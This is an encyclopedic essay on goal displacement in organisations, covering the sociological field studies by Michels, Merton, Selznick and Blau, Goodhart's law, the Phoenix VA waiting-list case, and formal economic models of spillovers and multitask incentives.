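# Goal displacement in organisations: when sub-units pursue local measures against the whole

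## What goal displacement is

Goal displacement occurs when an organisation, in practice, pursues a means to its goal, or the goal of one of its parts, in place of the goal itself. The idea comes from the sociology of organisations. Robert Michels described the process in German socialist parties and unions in 1911, and Robert Merton made it the central concept of an essay on bureaucracy in 1940. It has since spread to economics, management and public administration, because almost every large organisation divides its work and judges each part by a separate standard.

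*On the folly of rewarding A, while hoping for B* (Kerr, 1995, updating a 1975 article) describes how this happened in the health claims division of a large American insurance company. The company wanted its staff to pay surgical claims accurately, and it measured accuracy by counting returned cheques and letters of complaint. Policyholders complained loudly when they were underpaid but mostly kept quiet when they were overpaid. The physician's statement often left it unclear which of two operations, with different benefits, the surgeon had performed. Writing to ask would have lowered the percentage of claims the section paid within two days, another standard it was judged on. New staff in more than one section soon learned the informal rule "When in doubt, pay it out!"

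This could happen without anyone lying or wishing the company ill. An employee who followed the rule kept complaints down and met the two-day standard, but caused harm that neither number measured.

Each claims section is a sub-unit, a part of an organisation with its own task, information and measure of success. Factories, departments and military services can also be sub-units, and so can AI agents, which are language models with a role, tools and a task that they pursue over many steps. The complaint count is a local measure, a number or standard the organisation uses to judge one sub-unit. Managers who attach consequences to such a number usually call it a key performance indicator, or KPI.

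Two kinds of harm can follow. The first is distortion, in which effort shifts towards what the organisation measures and away from what it values. The same insurance company gave nearly all its staff a merit rise of 4 per cent. At most two people in a section got 5 per cent, and even the grossly negligent got 3 per cent, but anyone absent or late three times in six months got no rise. Kerr writes that the firm was "hoping for performance, while rewarding attendance", and it got attendance. Public agencies face a constant risk of distortion because, as Bohte and Meier (2000) point out in *Goal displacement*, the final social outcomes of an agency's work are hard to judge, so evaluators rely instead on outputs they can count, such as inspections or criminal cases solved.

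The other harm is to other sub-units. A spillover is the effect of one sub-unit's choice on another's results, and the offset is the part of the first sub-unit's gain that is cancelled by the resulting losses elsewhere. Suppose a purchasing department saves 10 by buying cheaper parts, and the assembly line then spends 4 on extra repairs. The offset is 4, and the organisation still gains. If the repairs cost 12, the purchasing department has met its target but the organisation is worse off overall. Distortion and offset can each occur without the other. For example, a department may neglect the unmeasured half of its own job without affecting any other department.

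### Three patterns under one name

Writers use "goal displacement" for at least three different things, only some of which require anyone to act in bad faith.

In the pattern Merton described, a rule becomes an end in itself. An office insists on strict procedure to secure consistency and impartiality. Its officials come to value the procedure for its own sake, and the office then cannot adapt when circumstances change. *Organizations*, a set of encyclopedia articles by Blau, Perrow and colleagues, summarises the pattern this way. An official who acts like this is sincere, and may well be the most conscientious person in the office.

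Charles Perrow, who wrote the article on goals in that set, doubted that much of the literature described goal displacement. He argued that many of the standard examples show only an inflexible means that someone should have changed, a means that never suited the goal, or a researcher applying an unrealistic standard of performance. He also thought that many organisations would fall into disorder if employees threw out the rules and worked out the organisation's goals for themselves from their own "truncated perspective". A rule that looks pointless to one employee may be useful elsewhere in the organisation. Perrow's argument seems right, and it sets a stricter standard of evidence than the anecdotes usually meet.

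In a different pattern, a sub-unit's own goal crowds out the organisation's. Perrow accepted that subgroups' goals can contribute to displacement and alter the character of the organisation. This doesn't require bad faith, since organisations largely encourage sub-units to promote their own goals. Perrow cites Philip Selznick's observation that the rest of the organisation expects groups such as sales, auditing or production to press their views forcefully, and loses the benefit of their perspective if they don't. A sales department that argues for sales is doing its job. Displacement begins when the department gets its way regardless of the harm to everyone else, which can be hard to distinguish from healthy conflict from the outside.

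Gaming is acting on a measure or plan to look better or receive more, without achieving the result it was meant to secure. Intention matters more here, though it comes in degrees. The claims staff exploited a gap in the measure and falsified nothing. The Phoenix hospital system of the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) went further. In 2014 the department's inspector general reported, in a passage reprinted in Phoenix New Times' *Phoenix VA Investigation*, that about 1,400 veterans without a primary care appointment were on the electronic waiting list and another 1,700 were waiting but were not on it, so the reported wait for those 1,700 had not started. AHRQ PSNet's *Review of Alleged Patient Deaths, Patient Wait Times, and Scheduling Practices* (2014), a US government summary of the inspector general's work, describes inappropriate manipulation of scheduling so that the facility could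 appear to meet VA quality metrics.

Even when someone plainly acts in bad faith, others in the organisation may not. Carrier Management (2017) reports on a study of a firm whose middle managers got subordinates to act unethically so that each unit could report the "right" numbers. Many employees raised ethical concerns, but most went along anyway, some only because they feared for their jobs. Niki den Nieuwenboer, one of the researchers, puts much of the blame on upper management, which watched the numbers and never checked that people were doing the work behind them.

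### Why shared plans are open to gaming

A local measure concerns one sub-unit. A shared planning instrument is a budget, target, forecast, target list or ledger that several sub-units contribute to and that guides them all. It is vulnerable because the sub-units that supply its information also receive allocations through it and are judged by it.

Kerr gives the example of a budget that sets next year's allocation according to this year's spending. The finance office reads spending as need, so a department that economises gets less and one that spends freely gets more. Kerr calls this principle "to those who spend shall more be given". The department's figures can all be accurate, because the error is in inferring need from spending. With production targets, the corresponding behaviour is the ratchet effect, in which a sub-unit holds back output because a good result now would raise its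 target later.

The damage is also wider than with a local measure. A misleading complaint count leads a company to misjudge one section, whereas a padded budget request takes money from departments that asked for what they needed, and the planner cannot see this. The Phoenix waiting list was somewhat similar. It left out more than half of the roughly 3,100 patients waiting without an appointment, so anyone who used it to plan clinics would have planned for too few patients.

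Separating the three roles is the obvious remedy, but its drawback is that the sub-unit usually has the relevant knowledge. Kerr notes that the people who would normally evaluate a new management programme, in human resources or organisation development, are often the same people who introduced it. They collect favourable anecdotes, and many are eager to avoid a formal evaluation. Outside consultants might step in, but they have to think about winning their next client.

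### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

Goodhart's law, which the economist Charles Goodhart formulated in a 1975 paper on British monetary management, holds that a statistical regularity tends to break down once someone puts pressure on it in order to control something. Campbell's law, named after the psychologist Donald Campbell, holds that the more people rely on a quantitative social indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt it and the more it will distort the process it monitors.

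Both laws can apply to a measure that was good to begin with. Steele (1999), in *What is Goodhart's Law?*, stresses that the regularity may be genuine but depends on the institutions in force when the data were collected. Complaint letters may have tracked accuracy fairly well until the insurance company started grading its staff on them.

Several distinct mechanisms can produce the breakdown, and Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, separate four:

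- Regressional: a measure is the goal plus some noise, so whoever selects the highest scorers selects partly for luck. With an inexact measure this is unavoidable.
- Extremal: the measure tracked the goal over the ordinary range, and selection pushes the system out to extremes where the old relationship no longer holds.
- Causal: the person who set the measure intervenes in a way that breaks its link to the goal. If a teacher trains general test-taking skill, the scores on two tests that used to move together will probably do so less closely.
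- Adversarial: another agent, with different goals, exploits the measure. The familiar illustration is the bounty on dead cobras in colonial India, which supposedly led people to breed them.

Only the adversarial mechanism requires a second party with its own goals. In the other three, the score and the goal diverge even if every sub-unit behaves impeccably. Excellent numbers and disappointing results therefore do not prove that a department put its own interests first. Its superiors may have picked a department that was merely lucky, or pushed a good measure beyond the range where it works.

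### Official and operative goals

Goal displacement presumes that the organisation has a goal to displace, which is less obvious than it sounds. Perrow distinguished official goals, which appear in public statements, from operative goals, which the organisation pursues through its actual policies. In a passage that Kerr quotes, Perrow calls official goals "purposely vague and general". Kerr's example of an official goal is that all Americans are entitled to health care. The operative version would specify where the money comes from and which other goals lose out, and far fewer people would accept it.

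An organisation's official goals can differ widely from its actual policy. Perrow describes a general hospital in which control passed from the trustees to the doctors and then to administrators. The official statements changed only gradually, while the hospital turned from serving poor Jewish patients to serving middle-class Jews and gentiles, put more weight on research relative to teaching, and began to compete with non-Jewish hospitals, which it had previously avoided. Someone who took the official statements as the standard would call this goal displacement, though someone who looked at policy could say that the people in charge had changed the goal, as they were entitled to do.

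Whether a change counts as goal displacement also depends on what one takes the goal to be. When the American foundation for infantile paralysis expanded from polio to other diseases, it changed its goal if that goal was to fight polio, but only its means if the goal was to research disease or keep the foundation alive. Kerr adds a more cynical possibility, that some organisations that complain about the behaviour they reward may be getting what they want.

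In its strongest form, the objection is that an organisation is a coalition of interest groups, and "the goal of the whole" is only a name for whatever the winning group wants. Perrow accepted much of this, concluding that the serious student of the subject finds no certainty about what to label a goal. But this doesn't make the concept useless. The objection succeeds against anyone who takes the goal from a mission statement or infers it afterwards from whatever went wrong. It is much weaker where the parties would agree on the point at issue. Managers and staff at the insurance company no doubt wanted different things, but it is hard to identify a group that wanted to overpay surgeons' patients.

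### A four-part test

A case of goal displacement by a sub-unit, in the sense that should worry the people responsible for the whole, has to meet four conditions:

1. Someone can state the organisation's goal independently of the measure.
2. The local measure improved.
3. The whole did worse than it could have done.
4. The sub-unit's conduct caused the loss.

The first condition is necessary because a score cannot displace a goal that consists of the score. The second is the easiest to establish but the least informative by itself. In *What's Measured Is What Matters*, a study of targets in English health care, Bevan and Hood (2006) describe government by targets as taking a part to stand for the whole. A *BMJ* article, *Have targets improved performance in the English NHS?*, lists four possibilities when an organisation reportedly meets a target: all may be well; performance may be good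 where it is measured but unacceptably poor elsewhere; the organisation may have met the target but missed its purpose; or it may have missed the target and concealed the failure. Because organisations have an incentive to game targets, neither government nor the public can tell from the reported figures which of these is true.

The third condition compares the outcome with what was achievable, so an improvement can still count as a loss. A hospital may do better than last year but worse than it would have done under a different measure. The fourth condition excludes bad luck, shortages and the three mechanisms in Manheim and Garrabrant's list that don't require a second party.

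Kerr's claims division is a weaker case on this test than it first appears. The aim of accurate payment and the incentive to overpay are both clear, so the case explains very well how a measure can encourage a loss. But Kerr gives no figures for complaints or overpayments, so the size of the loss is unknown. He also notes that the penalty for error was only one percentage point of a merit rise, so employees tended to ignore the rule about paying when in doubt.

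Phoenix is a better example because anyone can state the goal of timely care without mentioning a waiting list, and the reported waits were shorter than the real ones. The VA Office of Inspector General's final report, *Review of Alleged Patient Deaths, Patient Wait Times, and Scheduling Practices*, found that patients faced barriers to access that adversely affected the quality of their care. It remains uncertain how much of this the scheduling practices caused. AHRQ PSNet attributes the months-long waits to manipulation "in part", and a shortage of appointments would have kept some veterans waiting even if staff had kept the list honestly.

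Few kinds of evidence can establish all four conditions. A sociologist inside an office can watch what people do and hear their reasons, which is the best evidence about conduct, but seldom knows how well the office would otherwise have done. A modeller can assume a goal and derive the loss exactly, but this doesn't show whether any real organisation suffers that loss. Archives from factories and armed forces preserve the reported figures and sometimes candid accounts of how people arrived at them, but participants often dispute what the goal of a war is. Statistical comparisons across many schools, hospitals or firms offer the best chance of estimating the loss in real organisations, but researchers usually have to infer the conduct behind it. Experiments with people or AI agents can in principle establish all four conditions, because the experimenter assigns the goal, records each move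 and can run the same task again without the local measure. However, the organisations in these experiments are small and short-lived, and their members have no part in choosing the goal.

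## Sociological explanations and the field studies behind them

Sociologists have explained goal displacement in several ways, and they disagree about motive. Robert Michels thought that paid officials protect the organisation that provides their living. Robert Merton thought that conscientious people grow attached to rules. Philip Selznick traced the problem to delegation, while James March and Herbert Simon traced it to the limits of attention. Peter Blau, V. F. Ridgway and Steven Kerr put more weight on what the organisation measures and rewards. The disagreement matters in practice because a manager who suspects selfishness will change the incentives, which may do little for a department that sincerely believes its own work matters most.

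### Party officials and the survival of the party

Michels studied European socialist parties and unions before the First World War, above all the German Social Democrats. These organisations were committed to democracy, so rule by a few should have been least likely there. The encyclopedia entry *Michels, Robert* connects Michels's book with his probably painful involvement in the revolutionary cause.

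Michels (1966), in *Political Parties*, a later edition of the 1911 book, built the argument in steps:

1. A party with thousands of members cannot settle its business in open meetings, so the members elect delegates.
2. The work grows more complicated, and salaried specialists replace delegates who had kept their ordinary jobs.
3. The specialists learn things the members don't know, and stay in office long enough to become hard to replace.
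4. The members' control becomes a fiction. The leaders now depend on the party for their position and income, and they grow cautious about anything that might endanger it.

Michels reported that even the radical wing of the socialist parties did not object to the growth of party bureaucracy. The radicals reasoned that organisation was the only means to socialism, so the organisation already contained the party's revolutionary content, and nobody should sacrifice it for the sake of democratic form. The last step of this reasoning displaces the goal, because people who accept it see protecting the party as the same thing as pursuing socialism.

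Some of his evidence concerns careers. The German party opened a school for officials in Berlin in 1906. Of its 141 students in 1910–11, 52 already worked for the labour movement, 49 got jobs in it right after the course, and 40 had to go back to manual labour. Other evidence concerns how hard it is to remove leaders. In May 1906, 24 of the 27 socialist deputies in the Italian chamber resigned their seats after disagreeing with the rank and file about the general strike. The voters re-elected all but three of them.

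This is decent evidence that leaders were hard to remove, but oligarchy is different from goal displacement, since secure leaders could be more radical than the members they lead. Michels therefore needs the further claim, as Tolbert and Hiatt summarise it, that the elite's directives nominally reflect the members' shared interests but really follow the elite's personal interests in the organisation. The school and the resignations do little to establish this claim.

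Michels also made the theory hard to refute. The Ruhr miners' strike of 1905 looked like a revolt against the union leaders, but Michels replied that the leaders had been stirring the miners up for months. He held that leaders always beat the masses "if only they remain united", so any defeat can count as proof of disunity. Jacobin's *Robert Michels Was a Flawed Theorist of Political Oligarchy* (2024) credits him with sharp insights into bureaucracy but calls his "iron law of oligarchy" seriously flawed. That seems fair, because Michels presented a possible chain of events as inevitable.

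### Discipline that outlasts its purpose

In an essay on bureaucracy reprinted in *Social Theory and Social Structure*, Merton (1957) started from the fact that a large office needs people to behave reliably. To get this, the office cultivates a strong sense of duty and of the limits of one's authority. It makes these sentiments stronger than the work requires, much as an engineer adds a margin of safety to a bridge. Officials then become attached to the rules themselves, and the habits that make the office efficient in general make it inefficient in cases the rule-makers did not foresee.

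Promotion by seniority, pensions and regular salary increments strengthen goal displacement by rewarding conformity, and Merton thought they also induced timidity. Training has a similar effect. Merton borrowed the economist Thorstein Veblen's phrase "trained incapacity" for skills that worked in the past but become blind spots when conditions change.

Solidarity among colleagues also plays a part. Officials who rise by seniority have little reason to compete with one another, and they readily unite against outsiders. Merton cites a report that bureaucrats who felt slighted by an incoming elected superior withheld detailed information from him and so led him into errors. If he tried to dominate them, they might bring him more documents than he could sign, let alone read. A subordinate unit can defeat its superior this way without disobeying an order, because it supplies the information the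 superior needs to decide. Merton thought it too simple to blame vested interests alone, because officials also take pride in their craft and resist changes that others impose on it.

His best-known example is Bernt Balchen, the Norwegian pilot who flew Admiral Byrd over the South Pole. Balchen applied for American citizenship, which required five years' continuous residence. The authorities ruled that he had broken his residence by going to Antarctica, although he had travelled on an American-flagged ship, with an American expedition, to a region that Americans claimed.

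The case is weaker evidence than it looks. The naturalisation bureau explained that treating the expedition's base as American soil would trespass on international questions outside its authority. This was a reasonable concern, since few governments would want clerks to settle territorial claims in Antarctica when processing a pilot's application. Perrow's warning about seemingly pointless rules therefore applies to the most famous example in the literature. Merton's essay proposes a mechanism and illustrates it with other people's reports, so it does not establish how often rules harm the purposes behind them.

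### Delegation and the Tennessee Valley Authority

Selznick moved the explanation from the individual official to the department. Leaders delegate because they cannot do everything themselves, and delegation brings gains in skill. But a specialised unit also acquires its own staff, training, outside contacts and reputation, and as its members come to have a stake in these, the interests of different units diverge. Each unit develops a doctrine that presents its own needs as those of the whole organisation, and decisions start to depend on the contest between units as well as on the problem itself.

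Philip Selznick studied goal displacement in the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federal agency that the Roosevelt administration set up in 1933 to build dams, generate power and develop a poor region of the American South. The TVA also ran an agricultural programme, which included distributing fertiliser. Its leaders had promised to work through local institutions, a policy they called the grass-roots approach. In agriculture, this meant working with the state land-grant colleges, which had a duty to teach farming, and their extension services, which already had an agent in most counties.

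*TVA and the Grass Roots* (Selznick, 1949) describes how the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA) carried out its agricultural programme through the land-grant colleges. This gave the TVA experienced staff and the support of people who might otherwise have fought it. But the colleges had other commitments, especially to the American Farm Bureau Federation and the better-off farmers it represented. People who shared the colleges' outlook came to run the TVA's agricultural work, and they defended the colleges inside the agency. They opposed the Soil Conservation Service and the Farm Security Administration, a New Deal agency that helped poor farmers and tenants. They also pressed the TVA to give up its policy of keeping a broad strip of land around its reservoirs in public ownership. The TVA eventually changed its programme to keep its local partners.

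Selznick called this process co-optation, in which an organisation brings outsiders into its leadership or policy-making to head off a threat to its stability. In formal co-optation, the outsiders share public responsibility but have little power. Selznick found the informal kind in the agricultural programme, where outsiders gained real influence that nobody openly acknowledged.

Unlike at Kerr's insurance company, nobody in the TVA case was trying to raise a score or had to falsify anything. The agricultural staff could sincerely believe that what was good for the extension services was good for the valley. A better performance indicator would not obviously have helped, because the disagreement was about whom the programme was for.

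### Sub-goals and limited attention

In 1935 Herbert Simon, a 19-year-old student, interviewed officials in Milwaukee about the city's parks. According to Rothstein's *Holding Accountability to Account* (2008), he was puzzled that school board and public works officials could not agree whether to spend spare money on supervising children's play or on maintaining the grounds. The school board thought mostly of recreation, and the public works administrators mostly of green space. Nothing in the account suggests that either side stood to gain personally.

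Simon later developed this sort of observation with James March in *Organizations* (1958). Nobody can pursue a large goal directly, so an organisation breaks it into sub-goals and gives one to each department. People in the department spend their days on that sub-goal and notice the events that bear on it. They talk mainly to colleagues with the same task, who confirm their impressions. Their job also filters the information they get from outside, because it determines which customers, reports and complaints they see. Eventually they judge a proposal by its effect on the sub-goal alone. March and Simon called this "identification with sub-goals".

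The process stems from scarce attention. Jonaityte and Warglien, in *Attention and Organizations*, explain that organisations design tasks to fit what one person can attend to, and that this division of labour then shapes what specialists perceive. Consistent with this account, executives in an early experiment tended to see the parts of a situation that concerned their own department.

Filtering also affects shared plans. March and Simon used the term "uncertainty absorption" for what happens when people pass on a conclusion without the evidence behind it. Suppose a sales office looks at patchy orders and guesses that demand will be between 6,000 and 14,000 units, then sends the factory a forecast of 10,000. The factory hires and buys for 10,000 without knowing how uncertain the figure was. The sales office has gained influence over the factory without seeking it, and if its forecasts are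 habitually optimistic, the warehouse ends up with surplus stock.

This is a very plausible explanation of why people honestly take a narrow view, and it doesn't assume they are selfish, fearful or lazy. It explains less well why people knowingly favour their own unit. *Herbert Simon's theories of organizations*, an essay on Simon's earlier book *Administrative Behavior*, objects that he assumed members would orient themselves towards the organisation's objectives when he needed to explain why they would. It also says the book has too little about conflicts of interest between an organisation's members. A sales office may report 10,000 because it absorbed the uncertainty or because it wants plenty of stock, and the factory receives the same number either way.

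March and Simon offered the propositions in *Organizations* for others to test, but researchers have mostly cited them and rarely tried to test them against data. Wilden, Hohberger and colleagues (2019), in *60 Years of March and Simon's Organizations*, found 5,168 articles that cited the book and observed that scholars had used its ideas selectively.

### Counting interviews in an employment agency

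In *The dynamics of bureaucracy*, first published in 1955, Blau (1963) looked much more closely at daily office work by studying personal relations in two government agencies. The book began as his dissertation, which the National Academy of Sciences (2024) calls pathbreaking in a memoir. One of the agencies was a public employment office, where interviewers matched job seekers with vacancies that employers had reported.

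The office at first judged its interviewers by the number of interviews they held. A quick interview counted as much as a careful one, and finding a suitable vacancy took time that could have gone into the next interview. The interviewers therefore kept interviews short and placed very few applicants in jobs.

The agency then introduced fuller statistics, including how many people each interviewer referred to employers and placed in jobs. This directed attention back to placement, but it also made interviewers compete for vacancies. They were supposed to share the vacancies they received so that a colleague with a suitable applicant could fill them. But the record credited whoever made the placement, so interviewers could improve their chances of getting the credit by keeping vacancies to themselves.

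Blau compared two sections that responded differently. Interviewers in one competed and hid vacancies from each other, while those in the other mostly shared them. Within the competing section, the more competitive interviewers tended to make more placements, but the cooperating section was better at filling the vacancies it received. Some of an individual's extra placements were ones that colleagues would otherwise have made. This is an offset in the sense defined earlier, among people doing the same job in the same room.

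Anyone who ranked individuals in the competing section would have rewarded the behaviour that held the section back. Both sections worked under the same statistical system, so the statistics alone do not explain why they responded differently. Blau pointed to differences in how much weight the supervisors gave the records and how secure the interviewers felt in their jobs. In his later article *Formal Organization*, he argues more generally that evaluation by performance records tends to alter the structure of work groups and reverse the flow of interaction between superior and subordinate.

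The sections were small, though, and differed in several ways at once. Blau could not assign interviewers to sections or switch the supervisors to see the effect. Cooperation may have raised the number of placements, or secure and experienced staff may have been both more cooperative and better at the job.

### Ridgway and Kerr on measures and rewards

*Dysfunctional Consequences of Performance Measurements*, a 1956 article by Ridgway, considers single measures and two obvious remedies for their problems, which are to use several measures or to combine them. Martin, an emeritus professor who summarised the article, lists several cases in which a single measure went wrong. Investigators in a law enforcement agency had a quota of eight cases a month, and towards the end of the month they picked quick, easy cases while more urgent and difficult ones waited. Factory managers with a production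 quota worked through the easy orders, ignoring the sequence in which orders had arrived. Managers who wanted to set monthly production records neglected repairs.

Someone evaluated on several measures must decide how to trade one against another. Ridgway cited the management writer Peter Drucker, who had recommended a balanced set of measures ranging from market standing and profitability to public responsibility. Such a list does not show a manager whether a gain in one area is worth the loss in another. The manager may also relieve pressure on one item by neglecting another.

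A composite measure weights each item and adds up the results. It gives people less reason to sacrifice one item for another, but somebody has to choose the weights. In an Air Force example, a composite score for crews led to tension, lower morale, antagonism between crews and distorted communication. The score may still have described each crew reasonably well.

Ridgway's point about measures meant only for information is probably the most useful part of the article for anyone who runs an organisation. According to Psych Safety's *Dysfunctional Consequences of Performance Measurements*, he argued that people read even these measures as defining what matters in the job. Even if a manager truthfully says that a new dashboard has no consequences, staff can still infer priorities from what it measures.

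His evidence was a collection of cases taken from other writers, some of them on Soviet planning. Such cases can show that each type of measure sometimes fails, but not how often. In *Measuring and Managing Performance in Organizations*, Austin (1996) deliberately looked for failures because the existing literature dwelt on success stories. The book's foreword claims that dysfunction is the rule, not the exception, but examples chosen because they went wrong cannot support a claim about frequency.

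Kerr offered a plainer explanation, in which employees find out what brings rewards and do it, while their managers go on hoping for something else. These employees need not have absorbed the wrong values, like Merton's official, or see too little, like March and Simon's specialist. Kerr blamed whoever designed the rewards, and attributed their mistake to managers' fascination with objective criteria, their attention to the behaviour they can most easily see, hypocrisy, and a concern for fairness that sometimes overrides efficiency.

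Besides the insurance company, Kerr drew on a questionnaire in which employees of a manufacturing firm said what conduct they thought would bring approval or disapproval. Some expected approval for playing safe or agreeing with the boss. Their answers show what they believed about the reward system, which matters because beliefs guide behaviour, but not how they behaved or what the firm lost. An employee who thinks the boss likes agreement may still speak up when a machine is about to break.

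### Were the original goals clear?

Doubts about official goals affect some of these studies more than others. Blau's employment agency is the safest case, because almost everyone would accept that it existed to put people into jobs. Michels's party is less clear, because socialists argued fiercely about reform and revolution, and a cautious leader might have been pursuing one version of the goal. The TVA had several purposes, and its grass-roots policy promised local people a say. Someone who took that promise as the goal could call the colleges' influence a success.

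This difficulty is common in public administration. Rothstein quotes Clarence Ridley and Simon, who concluded in 1938 that the most serious obstacle to measuring city services was defining their objectives in measurable terms. Judging a library requires deciding whether the quality of the books counts, and using a mortality index for public health requires deciding whether all lives should count equally. Rothstein also cites the political scientist James Q. Wilson, who joked in 1989 that State Department bureau chiefs would be on welfare if their pay depended on proving they had met their objectives.

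A vague goal makes displacement harder to prove, and probably also more likely. March and Simon made this vagueness part of their explanation. They called a goal operational if people can tell whether a particular action advances it. When the goal of the whole is not operational, people fall back on sub-goals that are. A diplomat can more easily show that a meeting took place than that it advanced the national interest. Selznick took a similar view of the TVA. The grass-roots doctrine was so abstract that it gave staff little guidance on which local institutions to work with or on what terms, and the best-organised local interests shaped those choices instead.

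### What a single case can show about cause

Fieldwork revealed details that a table of results would not have shown. Selznick could follow a policy on reservoir land from its adoption to the arguments against it and identify who made those arguments, and Blau could watch an interviewer withhold a vacancy.

It is much harder to say what would have happened without the colleges. Congress or hostile farmers might have crippled the TVA's agricultural programme, or a bolder agency might have helped more tenants. *Power Plays*, a later historical study of the TVA that re-examines Selznick's work, stresses New Deal disputes, the politics of policy networks and "ruthless domination". On that reading, the agency changed course because one side won a political fight. The two accounts overlap on much of what happened but suggest different remedies. If Selznick is right, any agency that delegates to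 strong partners should expect something similar, whereas if the fight was decisive, different winners could have used the same arrangements for quite different ends.

Selznick treated the TVA as a source of concepts for studying other organisations, and co-optation has proved useful for this. But we cannot infer from one agency how often delegation leads to displacement. That would take a comparison of many organisations, including those that delegated and kept to their goals, but sociologists tend not to study such cases.

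### When displacement is useful adaptation

An organisation that never changed its aims would often fail. Blau recognised this and described a "succession of goals", in which an organisation achieves or outgrows one aim and takes up another, as the polio foundation did when it moved to other diseases. Merton also accepted that following rules is generally efficient, so an office that treats most people consistently may inevitably produce some cases like Balchen's.

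Selznick thought that organisations have to adapt to the people they depend on, and that the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA) had good reasons to seek local support. In *Leadership in Administration* (1957), he argued that an organisation becomes an institution when its members value it beyond the technical needs of the task. Michels and Merton had deplored something close to this, but Selznick thought it could be a strength because it gives people a reason to defend standards that no rule spells out. In his view, the leader's job is to protect the organisation's integrity, meaning its distinctive values and competence, while it makes the compromises it needs to survive. Goodstein (2015), in *Philip Selznick and the Problems of Organizational Integrity and Responsibility*, shows that Selznick kept returning to the threats to that integrity.

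This is a sensible standard, but it leaves a lot to judgement, since the people who made a compromise will usually say that it preserved what mattered. A compromise may be easier to judge after some time has passed. In *Prisoners of Myth*, Hargrove (2001) built on Selznick's study and followed the TVA's leadership from 1933 to 1990 as a case of organisational evolution and decline. A bargain that protects a new agency can constrain it decades later. Selznick's complaint about the agricultural programme was in any case narrower than an objection to compromise. The TVA had given its partners real power over policy while describing the arrangement as grass-roots democracy, which made it difficult for anyone, including its own directors, to ask whether the bargain was still justified.

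## Formal models of local measures and shared plans

Selznick could not observe how the TVA's farm programme would have gone without the colleges. Economists and computer scientists avoid this problem by modelling hypothetical organisations simple enough to solve mathematically. They specify what each sub-unit can do, how the organisation scores it and what counts as success for the whole, then calculate what the sub-units will choose and how much the whole loses. The models are most useful for showing which conditions make the loss large, since a manager can often check whether those conditions hold.

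### Spillovers between two departments

Suppose two departments of a company share a workshop. Each decides how many jobs, x, to send there in a week, and the company scores each department at 10x − x². The first few jobs add a lot to the score, and later ones add less. Each job also delays the other department, causing it a loss of 4 that doesn't appear in the score of the department that sent the job.

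A department that cares only about its own score will add jobs until another job would no longer raise it. The score rises at the rate 10 − 2x, which reaches zero at x = 5, so each department sends five jobs and scores 25. But each also causes the other a loss of 20, so the company gets only 2 × (25 − 20) = 10.

Someone responsible for both departments would also count the delay. The rate then becomes 10 − 2x − 4, which reaches zero at x = 3. Each department scores only 21, but the other loses 12 instead of 20, so the company gets 2 × (21 − 12) = 18. When a department goes from three jobs to five, its score rises by 4 but the other department loses 8.

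Deducting the cost of delay from the score of the department that suffers it wouldn't change either department's behaviour. If both departments send three jobs, each nets 9. If one switches to five, it nets 25 − 12 = 13, while the other falls to 21 − 20 = 1. If both send five, each nets 5. Five is the better choice whatever the other department does, because a department cannot reduce the delay it suffers by sending fewer jobs itself. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side's best choice leaves both worse off. A chief executive who compared the departments after only one had switched would see scores of 13 and 1, and might well promote the manager who had caused the other department's loss.

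The company's loss grows with the square of the spillover. If each job costs the other department c, each department's excess jobs cost the company c²/4. With c = 4 the company loses 8 in all, but with c = 1 it loses only 0.5 out of a possible 40.5. Most departments affect each other slightly, and a company can usually ignore these small effects.

Spillovers can also be beneficial. If each job helped the other department by 4, seven jobs would be best for the company, but the departments would still stop at five. This kind of loss is harder to notice because nobody complains about help they never received. Blau's interviewers caused a similar loss when they kept vacancies from colleagues who had suitable applicants.

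### Several tasks, only some of them measured

A measure can distort effort even when only one person is involved, if that person has more than one task. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, discussed the dispute over paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder. Opponents expected them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and written expression, which the tests didn't cover, and thought a fixed wage would be better than a bonus based on the scores alone.

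The usual economic model of incentives couldn't represent this objection because it gave the employee only one task. Holmstrom and Milgrom gave the employee several tasks, which compete for time and attention. They also assumed that people will do some work without a bonus, since most enjoy their job up to a point. A bonus therefore affects both how hard someone works and what they work on.

Suppose tests measure basic skills accurately and don't measure thinking skills at all. The best bonus for basic skills is then

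bonus = B₁ − d × B₂

where B₁ is the value of a little more effort on basic skills, B₂ is the value of a little more effort on thinking skills, and d is the amount of effort on thinking skills that a unit of extra effort on basic skills displaces. If an hour on basic skills is worth 10 to the school, an hour on thinking skills is worth 8, and each extra hour on basic skills displaces half an hour on thinking skills, the best bonus is 10 − 4 = 6. If thinking skills were worth 20 an hour, the best bonus would be zero. When the tests are noisy and teachers dislike risk, the school should reduce a positive bonus further, because it has to compensate them for an uncertain income. When the two kinds of teaching support each other, d is negative and the school should pay more for test results than their direct value.

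Holmstrom and Milgrom also give the extreme example of a building contractor. A homeowner can easily measure whether the contractor finishes on time, but can't measure courtesy or attention to detail, and a job done with neither is worthless. If the contractor can freely shift attention from these qualities to speed, any bonus for speed will lead the contractor to neglect them entirely. The best contract is therefore a fixed fee, even if the contractor doesn't mind risk. They note that clauses rewarding timely completion were rare in home remodelling but common in commercial construction, where buyers can specify and monitor quality.

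Holmstrom and Milgrom found other patterns that fit the model. In the electronics industry, companies were more likely to employ their own salespeople rather than use independent agents when each person's sales were hard to measure. Burger King and McDonald's owned about 30 per cent of their restaurants and franchised the rest. Franchisees paid at most 10 per cent of sales in royalties and kept what was left, while managers of company-owned restaurants typically had no explicit bonus on profit or sales. Their explanation is that franchisees also own the long-term value of the restaurant, so they have a reason to look after it while pursuing sales, whereas a salaried manager on a large sales bonus would not. These patterns are suggestive, but the researchers who gathered the facts did not set out to test the model, and other theories could explain some of them.

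Holmstrom and Milgrom also used the model to study how an organisation should divide a long list of tasks between two identical employees. They found that no task should be the responsibility of both, and that one employee should take the tasks that are easiest to measure, with strong bonuses, while the other takes the hardest to measure, with weak ones. Neither employee then has a reason to abandon unmeasured work for measured work.

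This advice is good when the tasks can be separated. Holmstrom and Milgrom accept that a worker may always be able to trade quality for speed, however the organisation arranges the jobs. Splitting tasks can also turn distortion within one job into a spillover onto another. If a company moves maintenance from a machine operator on piece rates to a new maintenance unit, the operator's job becomes easy to measure, but the operator can run the machine harder and leave the consequences to the new unit.

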